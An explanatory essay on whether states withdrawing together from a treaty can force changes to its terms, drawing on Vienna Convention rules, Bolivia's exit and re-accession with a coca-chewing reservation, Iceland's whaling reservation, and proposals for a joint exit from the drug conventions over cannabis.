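# Can a coalition of states withdrawing from a treaty force changes to its terms?

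## What withdrawal is and how it could change a treaty

Withdrawal from a treaty is a state's formal exit from it under the treaty's own rules. Some treaties, including the drug control conventions, call this denunciation. A state usually leaves by sending a short letter to the depositary (the government or organisation that keeps the official text), and its duties end after a set notice period. It normally needs nobody's permission. States withdraw more often than lawyers long assumed. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations.

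Some states that withdraw from a treaty only want to be out of it. Others leave, or threaten to, because they want different terms, and several states that want the same change can do so together. The question is whether such a coalition can force the remaining parties (the states still in the treaty) to agree to the change. The answer matters for any future agreement to limit the training of the most capable AI models, because its withdrawal rules would help determine what concessions a group of dissatisfied members could win by threatening to leave.

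### Changing a treaty from inside

A party that dislikes a treaty has three ordinary ways to change it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties, sets the rules for all three. Many of these rules are defaults that negotiators can replace in their own treaty.

The most thorough way to change a treaty is to amend it. Under Article 40, every party has a right to be notified of a proposed amendment and to take part in negotiating it, but the amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The old text still governs relations between a state that declines and the other parties. Some treaties instead let a specified majority bind every party, and others require consensus, so a single objection can block a change. Under any of these rules, a minority that wants new terms needs the agreement of states that are satisfied with the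 current ones.

A reservation, a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of a provision for itself, requires less of the other parties. But under the Convention's definition, a state makes a reservation when signing, ratifying or otherwise joining a treaty. A state that later regrets an article can therefore add a reservation only by leaving the treaty and rejoining (re-accession). Even then, Article 19 rules out reservations that the treaty prohibits or that are incompatible with its object and purpose.

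Article 41 covers inter se agreements, in which some parties change the treaty only among themselves. They may do this if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty is silent, they may do it so long as the other parties keep all their rights and carry no heavier duties, and the change does not affect a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Such an agreement suits states that want to deal differently with each other, but it does little for a state whose complaint is about what it owes to all the other parties.

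Each of these routes requires other states' consent, was available only at an earlier time, or applies only to certain kinds of complaint. A state can decide to withdraw on its own, which is a large part of withdrawal's appeal.

### The rules for leaving

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 sets a presumption against leaving treaties that have no provision on withdrawal or termination, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that leaves under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. Scholars still dispute whether this presumption matches customary law, Helfer notes, and states under enough pressure have ignored it. Indonesia withdrew from the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has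 no exit clause.

Three further rules affect how states can use withdrawal as a bargaining tool. Article 44 normally requires a state to leave the whole treaty, so a government that objects to one article must risk losing all the others. Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so the state can announce its departure, negotiate during the notice period, and cancel if the offer is good enough. Under Article 70, withdrawal ends only future duties, and the state remains responsible for violations it committed while it was a party. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer 2010) lists this responsibility among the legal consequences of exit.

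The most important default rule for a coalition is probably Article 55, under which a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force. If a treaty required forty ratifications to start and a mass exit left it with twelve parties, those twelve would still owe each other everything in it. A coalition therefore cannot end a treaty just by reducing its membership, unless the treaty provides for that. A 1931 convention on road signals, for example, was to end if fewer than five states remained, and the 1961 drug convention has its own termination rule.

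Withdrawing states also cannot bind the states that remain. Article 34 states the general rule that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without its consent. This rule protects the withdrawing states once their exit takes effect, and it protects the remaining parties from any new treaty the withdrawing states make among themselves.

Article 62 leaves a coalition very little room to avoid all this by arguing that circumstances have changed and the treaty no longer binds its members. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Helfer, writing in 2005, quoted another scholar's verdict that no state had ever successfully asserted the doctrine in court. He attributed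 this to states rarely needing it, since most treaties let them leave without giving a reason.

### Why negotiators write exits into treaties

Helfer explains withdrawal clauses as a form of insurance. Governments cannot know in advance whether a treaty will serve them. If they can leave, more of them will ratify, and they may accept deeper commitments than they would accept permanently. But if leaving is easy, states will leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will invest less in the treaty. Negotiators have to find conditions that deter opportunistic withdrawals without discouraging cautious states from joining, and Helfer doubts that they can do so with any precision.

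Much of this depends on the notice period. In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied how exit provisions vary. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on their work for the idea that long notice periods in particular reduce the temptation to free-ride, since no party can gain an immediate advantage by leaving. Helfer also sees the notice period as a cooling-off period in which the parties can renegotiate. This is more helpful when the withdrawing state has a fair grievance than when it is using the threat of exit to extract unfair concessions.

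Withdrawal clauses differ widely. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the International Monetary Fund, which a member may leave at any time, with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which no party could leave in its first three years and which then requires twelve months' notice. The Energy Charter Treaty has a sunset clause, a provision that keeps some duties in force after a state leaves. In this treaty, those duties apply to investments already made and last twenty years. Arms control treaties often require a state to give a reason for leaving. A party could leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it alone decided whether they had.

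In *Insuring the weak*, a conference draft, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that exit clauses have a second purpose, which is to protect members who expect to lose votes. Their model divides an international organisation into a core, which can push its policies through, and the weak, which cannot stop it. Membership is initially worth θ to the weak, and having no organisation is worth zero. The core can then adopt programmes that move an amount x from the weak to itself, leaving them with θ − x. If leaving carries no penalty, the weak do better outside once x is larger than θ. A core that wants to keep them will keep x from exceeding θ, even if nobody threatens to leave. Daßler and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that an exit clause has no effect because no state has used it.

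They also tested the idea on organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. Exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where every member has a veto. This fits the theory, but it is evidence about where founders put exit clauses, not about whether the clauses later won anyone better terms.

### Exit as leverage and exit as loss

The idea that the power to leave strengthens a complaint goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Dissatisfied customers of a firm or members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and protest (voice), and Hirschman argued that protest carries more weight when those in charge know the protesters might leave. He also warned that when leaving is easy, the people best able to press for reform may leave first, which weakens voice. Loyalty can keep them there long enough for protest to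 work.

Helfer applies the first half of this to states. Withdrawing, or threatening to, can give a state additional voice, either through leverage over the existing treaty or through a rival institution that it sets up with like-minded states. But this leverage exists only if the remaining parties mind the departure. The model above rests on the same assumption, since the core restrains itself because it wants the weak to stay. A coalition therefore needs critical mass, meaning that it must be large or important enough that the others would rather change the terms than go on without it.

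In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that voluntary membership does not prove that every member gains. Some states may be much worse off than before any cooperation began and still not withdraw. They stay because of the "go-it-alone power" of the states that gain, many of which would continue to benefit if the losers left. In his account of European monetary cooperation, Italy and the United Kingdom joined the European Monetary System because France and Germany could create it without them. The earlier arrangement of floating currencies was no longer available, and joining was better than being left out of the new one.

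In the notation of Daßler and colleagues, Gruber argues that weak states' outside option, meaning what they can expect outside the treaty, has fallen below zero, so they will stay even when x is larger than θ. Reviewing Gruber's book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance (2001) credited him with new insight into why states join, but disagreed with his explanation of why international institutions have grown in number and strength.

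Gruber's argument implies that a coalition's power to force changes by leaving depends less on its size than on which states belong to it. If its members can run a new regime by themselves, they can leave the old treaty, take its main benefits with them, and make the remaining states choose between the new terms and the old treaty without those benefits. If the members are losing under the present terms and the states that are winning can manage without them, threatening to leave gives them no leverage.

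Helfer's database contains joint exits, which he sorts into two broad types. In the first, states leave an old treaty because a later agreement on the same subject makes this a condition of ratifying. In the second, they leave technical treaties that set a common standard, such as those on road signs or the measurement of ships. Game theorists would expect some success with standards, because every state wants a shared rule more than it wants any particular rule. Once enough states have moved to a new standard, the rest have a reason to follow. Helfer offers this as a hypothesis for later research, and it is unclear how far it applies to treaties that restrain conduct. When some states leave a treaty that limits a weapon, the others do not obviously gain by accepting the limit the departing states prefer.

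The contrary expectation is that a state mainly loses influence by leaving. A state that breaks a treaty usually remains a member, but one that leaves can no longer send delegates to the treaty's conferences, use its dispute procedures or place its nationals on its monitoring bodies. The loss is smaller if the treaty belongs to a larger institution and the state stays in that institution. For example, a state that denounces a single labour convention keeps its seat in the International Labour Organization (ILO). If it leaves the ILO, it remains bound by every labour convention it has ratified but loses its say over them. Leaving may also reduce a state's cooperation with the other members outside the treaty. Averell Schmidt finds that they ratify 7.9% fewer agreements with the leaver in the seven years after its exit.

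A coalition that withdraws from a treaty loses its votes on amending it. Suppose forty of a hundred parties want an amendment that needs a two-thirds majority. If they stay, they need 27 more votes. If they all leave, the only states that can still propose or vote for the amendment are the sixty that did not want it. A joint exit can therefore work only if those sixty accept the change because of what they stand to lose.

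### Six possible results

Whether a given exit worked as leverage depends on what followed it. There are six possibilities.

1. The parties amend the text, and the new terms apply to everyone.
2. The leavers get an exemption, for instance by joining again with a reservation, and the text stays as it was.
3. A new treaty replaces the old one.
4. The leavers get a payment or concession outside the text.
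5. The leavers gain their release and nothing else, and the treaty continues without them.
6. Nothing changes, and the leavers return.

Only amendment and replacement give the remaining parties a new set of rules. An exemption also changes their obligations, but only toward the returning state, because under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention a reservation that frees that state from an obligation to the other parties also frees them from the same obligation to it.

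Several of Helfer's examples do not fit neatly into one category. The United States left the ILO and later UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, and rejoined each after it had changed its behaviour, which counts as a concession outside the text. But it rejoined UNESCO only in 2003, nineteen years after leaving, and many things besides American pressure could have changed the organisation in that time. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization early in the Cold War and returned within a few years, having accepted its description of their absence as a pause in participation. That is close to a return with nothing changed. When Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s, an amendment followed, but the United States proposed it, and it dealt with the right to withdraw.

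A state that withdraws can also end up with a different result from the one it sought. Trinidad and Tobago left a protocol that allows individuals to bring complaints before the UN Human Rights Committee, then rejoined with a reservation meant to exempt it from complaints about the death penalty. The Committee rejected the reservation and treated the country as a full party. In 2000 Trinidad and Tobago withdrew again, which released it from the protocol but did not secure the exemption it had wanted as a member.

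## Bolivia and the coca leaf: leaving a drug treaty to rejoin with an exemption

Bolivia also left a treaty, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, in order to rejoin with a reservation. Unlike Trinidad and Tobago, it got the exemption it wanted. The convention is the oldest of the three UN conventions that underpin international drug control. The case shows how a state can use withdrawal to get around an amendment rule it cannot satisfy, but it doesn't show what a coalition can do, because Bolivia acted alone.

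### What the Convention requires

Parties to the Convention must limit narcotic drugs to medical and scientific use. Schedule I, one of its lists of controlled drugs, includes the coca leaf, from which cocaine is made. People in the Andes have chewed the leaf for thousands of years for energy, hunger relief and ceremonies, none of which counts as medical or scientific use. Under Article 49, "coca leaf chewing must be abolished within twenty-five years" of the Convention's entry into force. Until then, a state could permit chewing only if it had reserved the right to do so when it joined.

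The United Nations' status record for the treaty, *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, lists 13 December 1964 as the date the Convention entered into force, so the 25-year deadline passed in December 1989. Bolivia counted from its own accession in 1976 and arrived at 2001, a date Russia later used too. By either count, the deadline had passed long before Bolivia challenged it. Peru and Argentina had made reservations on coca chewing when they signed but later dropped them, and Bolivia had joined without one.

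The ban was based on a report that a UN commission wrote in 1950 after a short visit to Peru and Bolivia. *Lifting the ban on coca chewing* (Jelsma, 2011) quotes the commission's head, who told an interviewer before the work began that chewing caused "racial degeneration". Yet the report accepted that chewing did not appear to be an addiction in the medical sense.

Bolivia had always kept a legal coca market, in breach of the Convention, and could perhaps have continued to. But its new constitution declared that coca in its natural state is not a narcotic, which put the country's highest law in open conflict with the treaty.

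### The failed amendment

Bolivia first tried to amend the treaty for all parties. On 12 March 2009, President Evo Morales asked the UN to delete the two paragraphs of Article 49 on coca chewing. The UN circulated his letter to the parties in *C.N.194.2009.TREATIES-2* (2009), a formal notice that also quotes the amendment rule in Article 47. Under that rule, an amendment takes effect if no party rejects it within eighteen months of its circulation. If any party rejects it, the UN's Economic and Social Council may decide whether to call a conference on it.

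The eighteen months for objections ended on 31 January 2011. By Jelsma's count, eighteen of the 184 parties objected, including every member of the G8. Egypt, Macedonia and Colombia had also objected but changed their minds. The United States had gathered a group of "friends of the convention" to oppose the proposal, although one objection would have been enough to stop it from taking effect automatically.

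A conference could have adopted the amendment by simple majority, but most of the objecting states did not want a conference because they feared other governments would propose their own amendments. Germany, the exception, offered to consider holding one. Several objectors also said they respected coca chewing as an indigenous custom. Jelsma, who supported the amendment, complained that the objectors would rather have Bolivia keep violating the Convention than change it by the proper procedure.

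He also suggested that Bolivia might not have to leave alone. Spain, Ecuador, Venezuela and Uruguay had backed the amendment, and Peru, Argentina and Colombia allowed coca chewing at home, so any of them could have left and rejoined with Bolivia, but none did.

### Out and back in

Bolivia deposited its withdrawal from the Convention on 29 June 2011. Under Article 46, quoted in the United Nations' *C.N.421.2011.TREATIES-26* (2011), a withdrawal received by 1 July takes effect on the following 1 January, and one received after that date takes effect a year later. Bolivia met the deadline by two days, so its withdrawal took effect on 1 January 2012.

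By then Bolivia had already applied to rejoin. On 29 December 2011 the UN received its instrument of accession with a reservation, which the United Nations' *C.N.829.2011.TREATIES-28* (2012) reproduces in full. Bolivia reserved the right to allow, in its own territory, traditional coca chewing, other cultural and medicinal uses of the natural leaf, and the cultivation, trade and possession necessary for those uses. It would rejoin only if the other parties let the reservation stand.

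Article 50 gave the other parties twelve months to object. Unless one third of them did so, the reservation would count as permitted. Jelsma's total of 184 parties included Bolivia, and no other state joined in the meantime, so 183 could object. A third of 183 is 61. *INCB Attacks Bolivia on Coca Stance*, a news report of the time, gave the threshold as 62, which is the result if Bolivia is counted (184 divided by 3 is 61.3, rounded up).

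Fifteen states objected, about 8% of the parties and a quarter of the number needed to block Bolivia's reservation. The United Nations' *C.N.94.2013.TREATIES-VI.18* (2013) records the outcome. Bolivia acceded on 11 January 2013, the day after the deadline for objections, and the Convention applied to it again from 10 February. It had been outside the Convention for a little over thirteen months.

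Almost as many states objected to Bolivia's reservation as had objected to its amendment: fifteen of 183, compared with eighteen of 184. Ten states objected both times. Eight earlier objectors, including Denmark, Malaysia and Ukraine, did not object to the reservation, while Finland, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Portugal objected for the first time. But by leaving the treaty and reapplying, Bolivia had raised the number of objections needed to stop it from one to 61.

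### Why the objectors fell short

States that stayed silent did not have to give reasons, so their motives are partly guesswork. Silence counted as consent, which helped Bolivia because many governments had no stake in coca. The exemption also covered only Bolivian territory. Every South American government had supported the amendment, and no state there or in Africa objected to the reservation.

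Blocking the reservation would also have kept a major coca producer out of a treaty it wanted to rejoin, and even the objectors did not seem to want that. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961, as amended by the Protocol* reproduces their statements. France wrote that it did not oppose Bolivia becoming a party, and the United States, Canada and Germany each accepted that the Convention would apply between them and Bolivia if the reservation passed. If 61 states had objected in this way, Bolivia would have stayed out. These governments could probably object on principle because they expected too few others to join them to block the reservation.

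Bolivia's own risk was larger. If 61 parties had objected, it would have had to stay outside the treaty or return on the terms it had just rejected. From outside, it could not have proposed another amendment, because Article 47 gives that right only to parties.

Bolivia did little to make its absence harm the other parties. In a law of June 2011, it promised to comply with the Convention until its new accession took effect, and Morales repeated the promise in his letter to the UN, with an exception for the coca provisions. The remaining parties therefore faced no threat of an unregulated cocaine producer. This makes it hard to credit the result to the kind of leverage Hirschman described, and the one-third rule explains more of it.

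### Was it an abuse?

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent body that monitors compliance with the drug treaties, responded within a week of the withdrawal. In *International Narcotics Control Board Regrets Bolivia's Denunciation of the Single Convention* (2011), it conceded that the step might fit the letter of the Convention but called it contrary to the spirit. It urged governments not to accept withdrawal and re-accession as a way to escape particular duties. In the next annual report, the Board's president warned that a hundred years of achievements in drug control would be at risk if other states did the same.

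Some of the objecting states were mainly worried about cocaine. The United States, for instance, expected the reservation to increase the supply of coca and therefore of cocaine. Others objected to the procedure. Sweden called it a misuse to leave a treaty solely to add a reservation, and Italy considered it a breach of good faith. Their concern is understandable, since the bar on late reservations means little if a party can leave and rejoin with one.

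Portugal and Russia argued more narrowly that Bolivia could not use the general procedure for reservations to obtain an exemption that the Convention's special rule on coca chewing was meant to limit. That rule allowed only temporary exemptions, and the time for those had run out.

Bolivia's defenders replied that its treaty obligations conflicted. Barrett (2011), in *Briefing on Bolivia's concurrent Drug Control and other International Legal Commitments*, argued that full compliance with the Single Convention would put Bolivia in breach of several other agreements it had joined, and that a reservation was the most proportionate way to resolve the conflict. The International Drug Policy Consortium, a network that campaigns for drug policy reform, agreed in *Bolivia’s legal reconciliation with the UN Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2011), and added that the INCB's appeal to governments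 was arguably an abuse of the Board's mandate.

Bolivia seems to have the better case on the wording of the Convention. Article 50 opens the procedure to any "State which desires to become a Party" and does not exclude former parties. It also applies to reservations "other than" those made under Article 49, which weakens the Portuguese and Russian argument. The other parties also had a year to refuse Bolivia's reservation. The objectors' worry about precedent is harder to dismiss, because although one exemption does little to a treaty, thirty might greatly weaken it. *Reform by subtraction* (2012) soon discussed the same route for other states that wanted drug law reform.

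An objection that fails to block a reservation still has some effect. Under Article 50, the objecting state need not assume any duty towards Bolivia that the reservation affects, and the United States, Canada, Germany and Japan all invoked this provision. Finland went further, declaring that the Convention would apply between the two countries without Bolivia benefiting from its reservation. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that treats the reservation as permitted. Mexico withdrew its objection in November 2018.

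### Iceland and the whaling moratorium

Iceland had already tried this in the International Whaling Commission, which had no one-third rule to settle the matter. In 1982 the Commission decided to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, a decision known as the moratorium. Norway lodged an objection and kept setting its own limits for minke whales. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and applied in June 2001 to return with a reservation stating that the moratorium did not bind it.

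At the July 2001 meeting, the members decided by 19 votes to 18 that they had the power to judge such a reservation, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001). They then rejected the reservation by 19 votes to none, with three abstentions. Sixteen members refused to take part because they considered the vote illegal. Iceland could attend only as an observer. In May 2002 the members voted 25 to 20 to uphold that status, and the Icelandic delegation walked out.

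Five months later, at a special meeting in Cambridge on 14 October 2002, the members reversed the result. After a series of procedural votes, they agreed by 19 to 18 that Iceland was a member, according to the International Whaling Commission (2002). The Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns against whaling, notes that Iceland cast the deciding vote on its own membership. Sweden voted in favour, but its authorities soon called the vote an "unfortunate mistake", Down To Earth's *On thin ice* (2002) reported. Sweden later lodged a formal objection to Iceland's reservation.

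The Animal Welfare Institute lists nineteen objecting states. Italy, Mexico and New Zealand went further and denied that the whaling convention was in force between them and Iceland. Iceland still resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Iceland and Bolivia each obtained an exemption alone, so a state does not need a coalition to get one. But Iceland's route was much less secure. Bolivia could count on uninterested states not to object, whereas Iceland needed a majority in a body that was almost evenly split over whaling, and a single changed vote would have altered the result.

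### What stayed the same

The whaling moratorium stayed in place for the other members of the Whaling Commission, and the text of the Single Convention did not change either. Article 49 still requires states to abolish coca chewing, and coca leaf is still in Schedule I. Bolivia's reservation gives no rights to coca users in Peru or Argentina, or to Bolivians abroad. Jelsma and Walsh write in *Coca Chronicles* that Andean migrants in Europe still face prosecution for bringing coca products home for their own use.

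Bolivia later tried to change the leaf's status for everyone by requesting, with Colombia's support, a critical review by the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the drug conventions, WHO assesses substances and recommends how strictly to control them, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs acts on its advice. Jelsma and Walsh report that researchers contracted by WHO for the review found no evidence that using the leaf causes clinically meaningful harm to public health. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence considered the findings in October 2025 but recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I.

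The committee's main reason was that coca leaf is "convertible", meaning that a clandestine manufacturer can easily and profitably turn it into a controlled drug. Jelsma and Walsh, who favour removing the leaf from the schedules, object that this criterion was written for precursors, chemicals whose molecules must change to become a drug. Cocaine is already in the leaf, and manufacturers only extract it. They add that the Convention's separate controls on coca cultivation would still apply if the leaf were removed from Schedule I.

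They also calculate that extracting a kilogram of cocaine from retail tea bags would take about 700,000 bags and cost almost $90,000, while the European wholesale price is around $20,000. This is a good answer to fears about packaged tea, but it does not cover trade in bulk leaf. The committee was also concerned about the growth of coca cultivation and the global cocaine market.

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs considered the recommendation at its session of 9 to 13 March 2026. Since WHO had proposed no change, the Commission did not need to vote, and coca leaf stayed in Schedule I. WHO (2026) says that countries can still protect traditional uses in their national laws.

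The European Union made a similar argument in supporting the recommendation, citing national exemptions and treaty reservations as proof that indigenous people could keep their traditions. Although several of its member states had formally objected to Bolivia's reservation in 2013, the exemption Bolivia won by leaving had become an argument for keeping the general rule.

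## Cannabis and the drug treaties: the joint exit that has been proposed

Bolivia withdrew alone, over the coca leaf, which people chew in only a few countries. Many more states have a reason to want different terms for cannabis. It is by far the most widely used illicit drug in the world, and several countries have legalised it for adults despite the same convention. Since at least 2003, researchers who favour reform have been working out how a group of states could use withdrawal to change their obligations, but no group has tried it.

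### What the treaties forbid

The Single Convention restricts cannabis to medical and scientific use, the same limit that conflicted with coca chewing. Article 4 applies this limit to production, trade, possession and use. Selling cannabis to adults for pleasure falls outside it, however strictly the government regulates the sales. The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking also requires parties to criminalize possessing, buying or growing drugs for personal consumption.

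The treaties leave some room for milder policies. The 1988 convention's requirement to punish users is subject to each state's constitutional principles, so a ruling by a state's highest court can release it from that requirement. Bewley-Taylor (2003), in *Challenging the UN drug control conventions*, discussed the possibility of several states using this exception together. But the exception concerns personal consumption, and it is hard to see how it could cover a licensed cannabis industry.

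The 1961 definition of cannabis has another gap, since it covers the plant's flowering tops and resin but not its leaves alone. Room and MacKay (2012), in *Roadmaps to Reforming the UN Drug Conventions*, note that several Indian states license shops selling bhang, a drink normally made from the leaves. The Netherlands instead kept possession a crime but told the police to ignore small sales in coffee shops. Nobody could legally supply those shops, so they had to buy their cannabis from illegal suppliers.

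This flexibility does not extend to legal sale for non-medical use. Jelsma, Boister and colleagues (2018), in *Balancing Treaty Stability and Change*, support legalisation but accept that the treaties clearly rule it out. They quote the INCB, which responded to Canada's plans by calling the limit to medical and scientific use a fundamental principle "to which no exception is possible".

Uruguay legalised adult use of cannabis in December 2013 and began retail sales in July 2017. Canada opened its legal market in October 2018. Malta, Luxembourg, Germany and the Czech Republic have since allowed adults to grow cannabis for themselves, and South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the ban on private use and cultivation in 2018. Adult use is now legal in some form in at least seven countries, though only Uruguay and Canada have nationwide retail markets. In the United States, 24 states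 had legalised adult use by the end of 2024, up from nine in early 2018, although federal law still prohibited it. The Dutch Treaty Database still lists all seven countries and the United States as parties to the Single Convention.

### Leaving together and rejoining

Room and MacKay suggest that like-minded states could withdraw and rejoin with reservations in parallel, as Bolivia did alone. Which treaties each state would have to leave depends on what it wants. A government that only wants to stop treating drug users as criminals could withdraw from the 1988 convention and return with a one-sentence reservation copied from Switzerland's. One that wants to license a cannabis market would also have to leave the 1961 convention and rejoin with reservations to the articles on punishable offences, possession and domestic trade. To allow private wholesalers, it would also need a reservation to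 Article 28, which gives a state agency control of the cannabis crop.

When giving notice of withdrawal, the group would announce that it intended to rejoin, and it would publish its reservations by the time the withdrawals took effect. Room and MacKay advise each state to rejoin only on condition that its reservation is accepted, because lawyers disagree about what happens if a state rejoins and its reservation is blocked. Some think the state is bound by the whole treaty, and others think it is not a party at all.

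They also discuss how broad the reservations should be. A reservation limited to cannabis would probably annoy fewer governments, but a general one would save a state from repeating the procedure if it later wanted to legalise another drug. A cannabis reservation might not cover every cannabis product, because the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances separately controls THC, the drug's main psychoactive ingredient. A state that wanted to license products made with isolated THC might have to leave that treaty too.

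Objections cannot block a reservation to the 1988 convention. The one-third rule that Bolivia faced still applies to the 1961 convention, and leaving as a group slightly lowers the number of objections needed to block a reservation. With 186 parties, if one state left alone, 185 would remain, and 62 objections would block its reservation. If thirty states left together, 156 would remain, and 52 objections would block each reservation.

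However, a group would have an advantage that Bolivia lacked. Defenders of the drug control system take pride in its near-universal membership, and blocking thirty reservations would leave thirty states outside it. Room and MacKay doubted that these defenders would accept losing even one country. They found that, as of 2012, no reservation to any of the drug treaties had ever been blocked, and they counted 162 in force.

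This record is a weak guide to how states would respond to legal cannabis. Many of those reservations concerned ordinary legal disagreements, such as those over extradition or the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Bolivia's exemption covered a traditional practice in one country, while thirty commercial cannabis markets would affect far more people and give neighbouring states more reason to fear smuggling. Opponents could also argue that a cannabis reservation defeats the convention's object and purpose. Room and MacKay reply that international law offers little guidance on identifying a treaty's purpose, so it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

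If the plan worked, each state in the group would have its own exemption, and the text would stay the same for everyone else.

### Threatening to leave

*Towards revision of the UN drug control conventions* (Bewley-Taylor, 2012) proposed a more ambitious use of withdrawal, developing an idea from Bewley-Taylor's 2003 article. If a large enough group of states began to leave, states that support prohibition might agree to amend the treaties to prevent the whole system from collapsing, and the group might not have to leave at all. The amendments would change the rules for all parties, and the group could press for them through regular meetings outside the Commission on Narcotic Drugs.

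A joint exit would put pressure on the remaining parties only if they need nearly every other state to take part. The preamble to the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961) says that effective measures against drug abuse require "co-ordinated and universal action". If that is true, even a modest number of departures would seriously damage those measures.

A coalition is very unlikely to be large enough to end the convention just by withdrawing. Under Article 46(3), the convention ends if withdrawals leave fewer than forty parties, the number Article 41 required for it to enter into force. In November 2002, when there were 179 parties, Bewley-Taylor calculated that 140 would have to leave. The Dutch Treaty Database now lists 186 parties to the convention as amended in 1972, so 147 would have to leave. If Chad is still bound only by the original text, as it was in 2009,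 the number rises to 148.

Even then, the 1988 convention would survive, because it has no termination clause.

If the United States and the seven other countries that have legalised cannabis all left, the Single Convention would still have 178 parties, more than four times the number it needs. But their departure would matter much more politically than their share of the membership suggests. The eight include three G7 economies, one of which, the United States, has done the most to defend the treaties. Bewley-Taylor describes how the United States has used economic pressure to keep other governments compliant, giving the INCB power it would not have by itself. American proposals also led to the 1972 Protocol, the only successful amendment to the drug treaties.

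The United States would be the most valuable member of a coalition, but it is one of the least likely to join because it can influence the treaties without leaving them. It also helped defeat Bolivia's amendment. A group without it would need other "critical" states that could withstand American opposition. Bewley-Taylor thought a cannabis group would probably be fairly small, and in that case he expected its members to seek their own exemptions rather than a new text for everyone.

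It is also unclear what such a group could threaten to take away. Countries that have legalised cannabis have already stopped applying the convention to it, so their leaving would change little more for the remaining parties on that drug. They could threaten to stop controlling heroin or cocaine, but few governments would believe them because they want those controls for their own reasons. The remaining parties would mostly lose the appearance of a universal system. That might worry the officials who run the system, but it seems a weak reason for governments that oppose legalisation to agree to it.

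Bewley-Taylor points out that like-minded states created the International Criminal Court and the treaty banning landmines without American support. Those states were writing new rules for themselves, whereas a group trying to amend the drug conventions would need the agreement of states that want to keep them as they are.

### Changing the rules among themselves

Jelsma and colleagues prefer an inter se agreement among states that have legalised cannabis. These states would agree to set aside the treaties' cannabis provisions among themselves and would notify the other parties. They would still have to prevent cannabis from reaching countries where it is illegal.

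A coordinated agreement would avoid several problems with withdrawal. No member would spend a year outside the system, the one-third rule would not apply, and two states would be enough to start. Members could also trade legally with each other, which individual reservations for domestic markets would not allow. Jelsma and colleagues hope this trade would let small farmers in traditional cannabis-growing countries supply the new legal markets. They also consider a single agreement tidier than a growing collection of different reservations.

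Room and MacKay had suggested something similar in 2012, with a group of states adopting a new drug treaty and relying on the principle that a later treaty prevails over an earlier one. They acknowledged that the old treaty would still govern the group's relations with states that had not joined the new one, so they advised keeping the old treaty's rules on international trade and changing only those on domestic markets.

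The legality of any such agreement depends mainly on whether the ban on non-medical use is essential to the Single Convention's purpose. Jelsma and colleagues argue that a group of states could serve the preamble's concern for "the health and welfare of mankind" by regulating cannabis instead of banning it. The INCB says that the limit to medical and scientific use is central to the system, and if it is right, states cannot set that limit aside among themselves.

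The convention's wording gives the INCB a strong argument, since Article 4 applies the limit to every listed drug as a general obligation. But the preamble treats drug control as a means of protecting health, and the definition of cannabis already leaves one part of the plant largely outside the ban. Neither reading is obviously wrong, but a group that acted on the more permissive one would have to expect other parties to dispute it.

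Smuggling would be a practical problem. Room and MacKay argue that governments can control licensed companies by threatening to take away their licences. The threat would give companies a reason not to export illegally, but it would do less to stop customers or criminal groups from buying legal cannabis and taking it across a border.

### Why no group has left

Governments that want legal cannabis have found it easier to ignore the treaty than to leave it. The INCB can criticise a party in its annual report, but Bewley-Taylor notes that it has no formal power to enforce the treaties or punish violations. Canada and Uruguay created legal markets while remaining parties, without asking other states to accept a reservation. If they had left first, they would have risked a formal dispute over whether they could return.

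Many other governments have avoided even openly breaching the treaties. Bewley-Taylor uses the term "soft defecting" for states that depart from the spirit of prohibition while insisting that they still comply. They can open needle exchanges or supervised injection rooms, or reduce penalties for possession, and defend each policy as a fair reading of the treaties. Legal cannabis sales are harder to defend. *Cannabis Regulation and the UN Drug Treaties*, a June 2016 briefing, called their tension with the treaties "the elephant in the room".

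Jelsma and colleagues worry that weak legal excuses damage respect for international law. They would rather a state admit that it is temporarily breaking the treaty while it looks for a lawful solution. Admitting this is more honest, but it may also make finding that solution much less urgent, because a government whose cannabis shops are already open gains little at home from negotiating a new agreement.

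Access to medicines is another reason to stay. The Single Convention governs trade in medical opioids such as morphine, as well as illegal drugs. Governments send the INCB annual estimates of what they need, and parties must not knowingly allow exports above the importing country's estimate. Room and MacKay describe this limit as applying to exports to any country or territory, so leaving should not automatically cut off a state's supply. Health officials might still fear delays or extra scrutiny. The risk would be most serious in poorer countries, where regulations and paperwork already make pain relief hard to obtain. Room and MacKay cite a World Health Organization estimate that 80% of the world's population lacks adequate access to treatment for moderate or severe pain.

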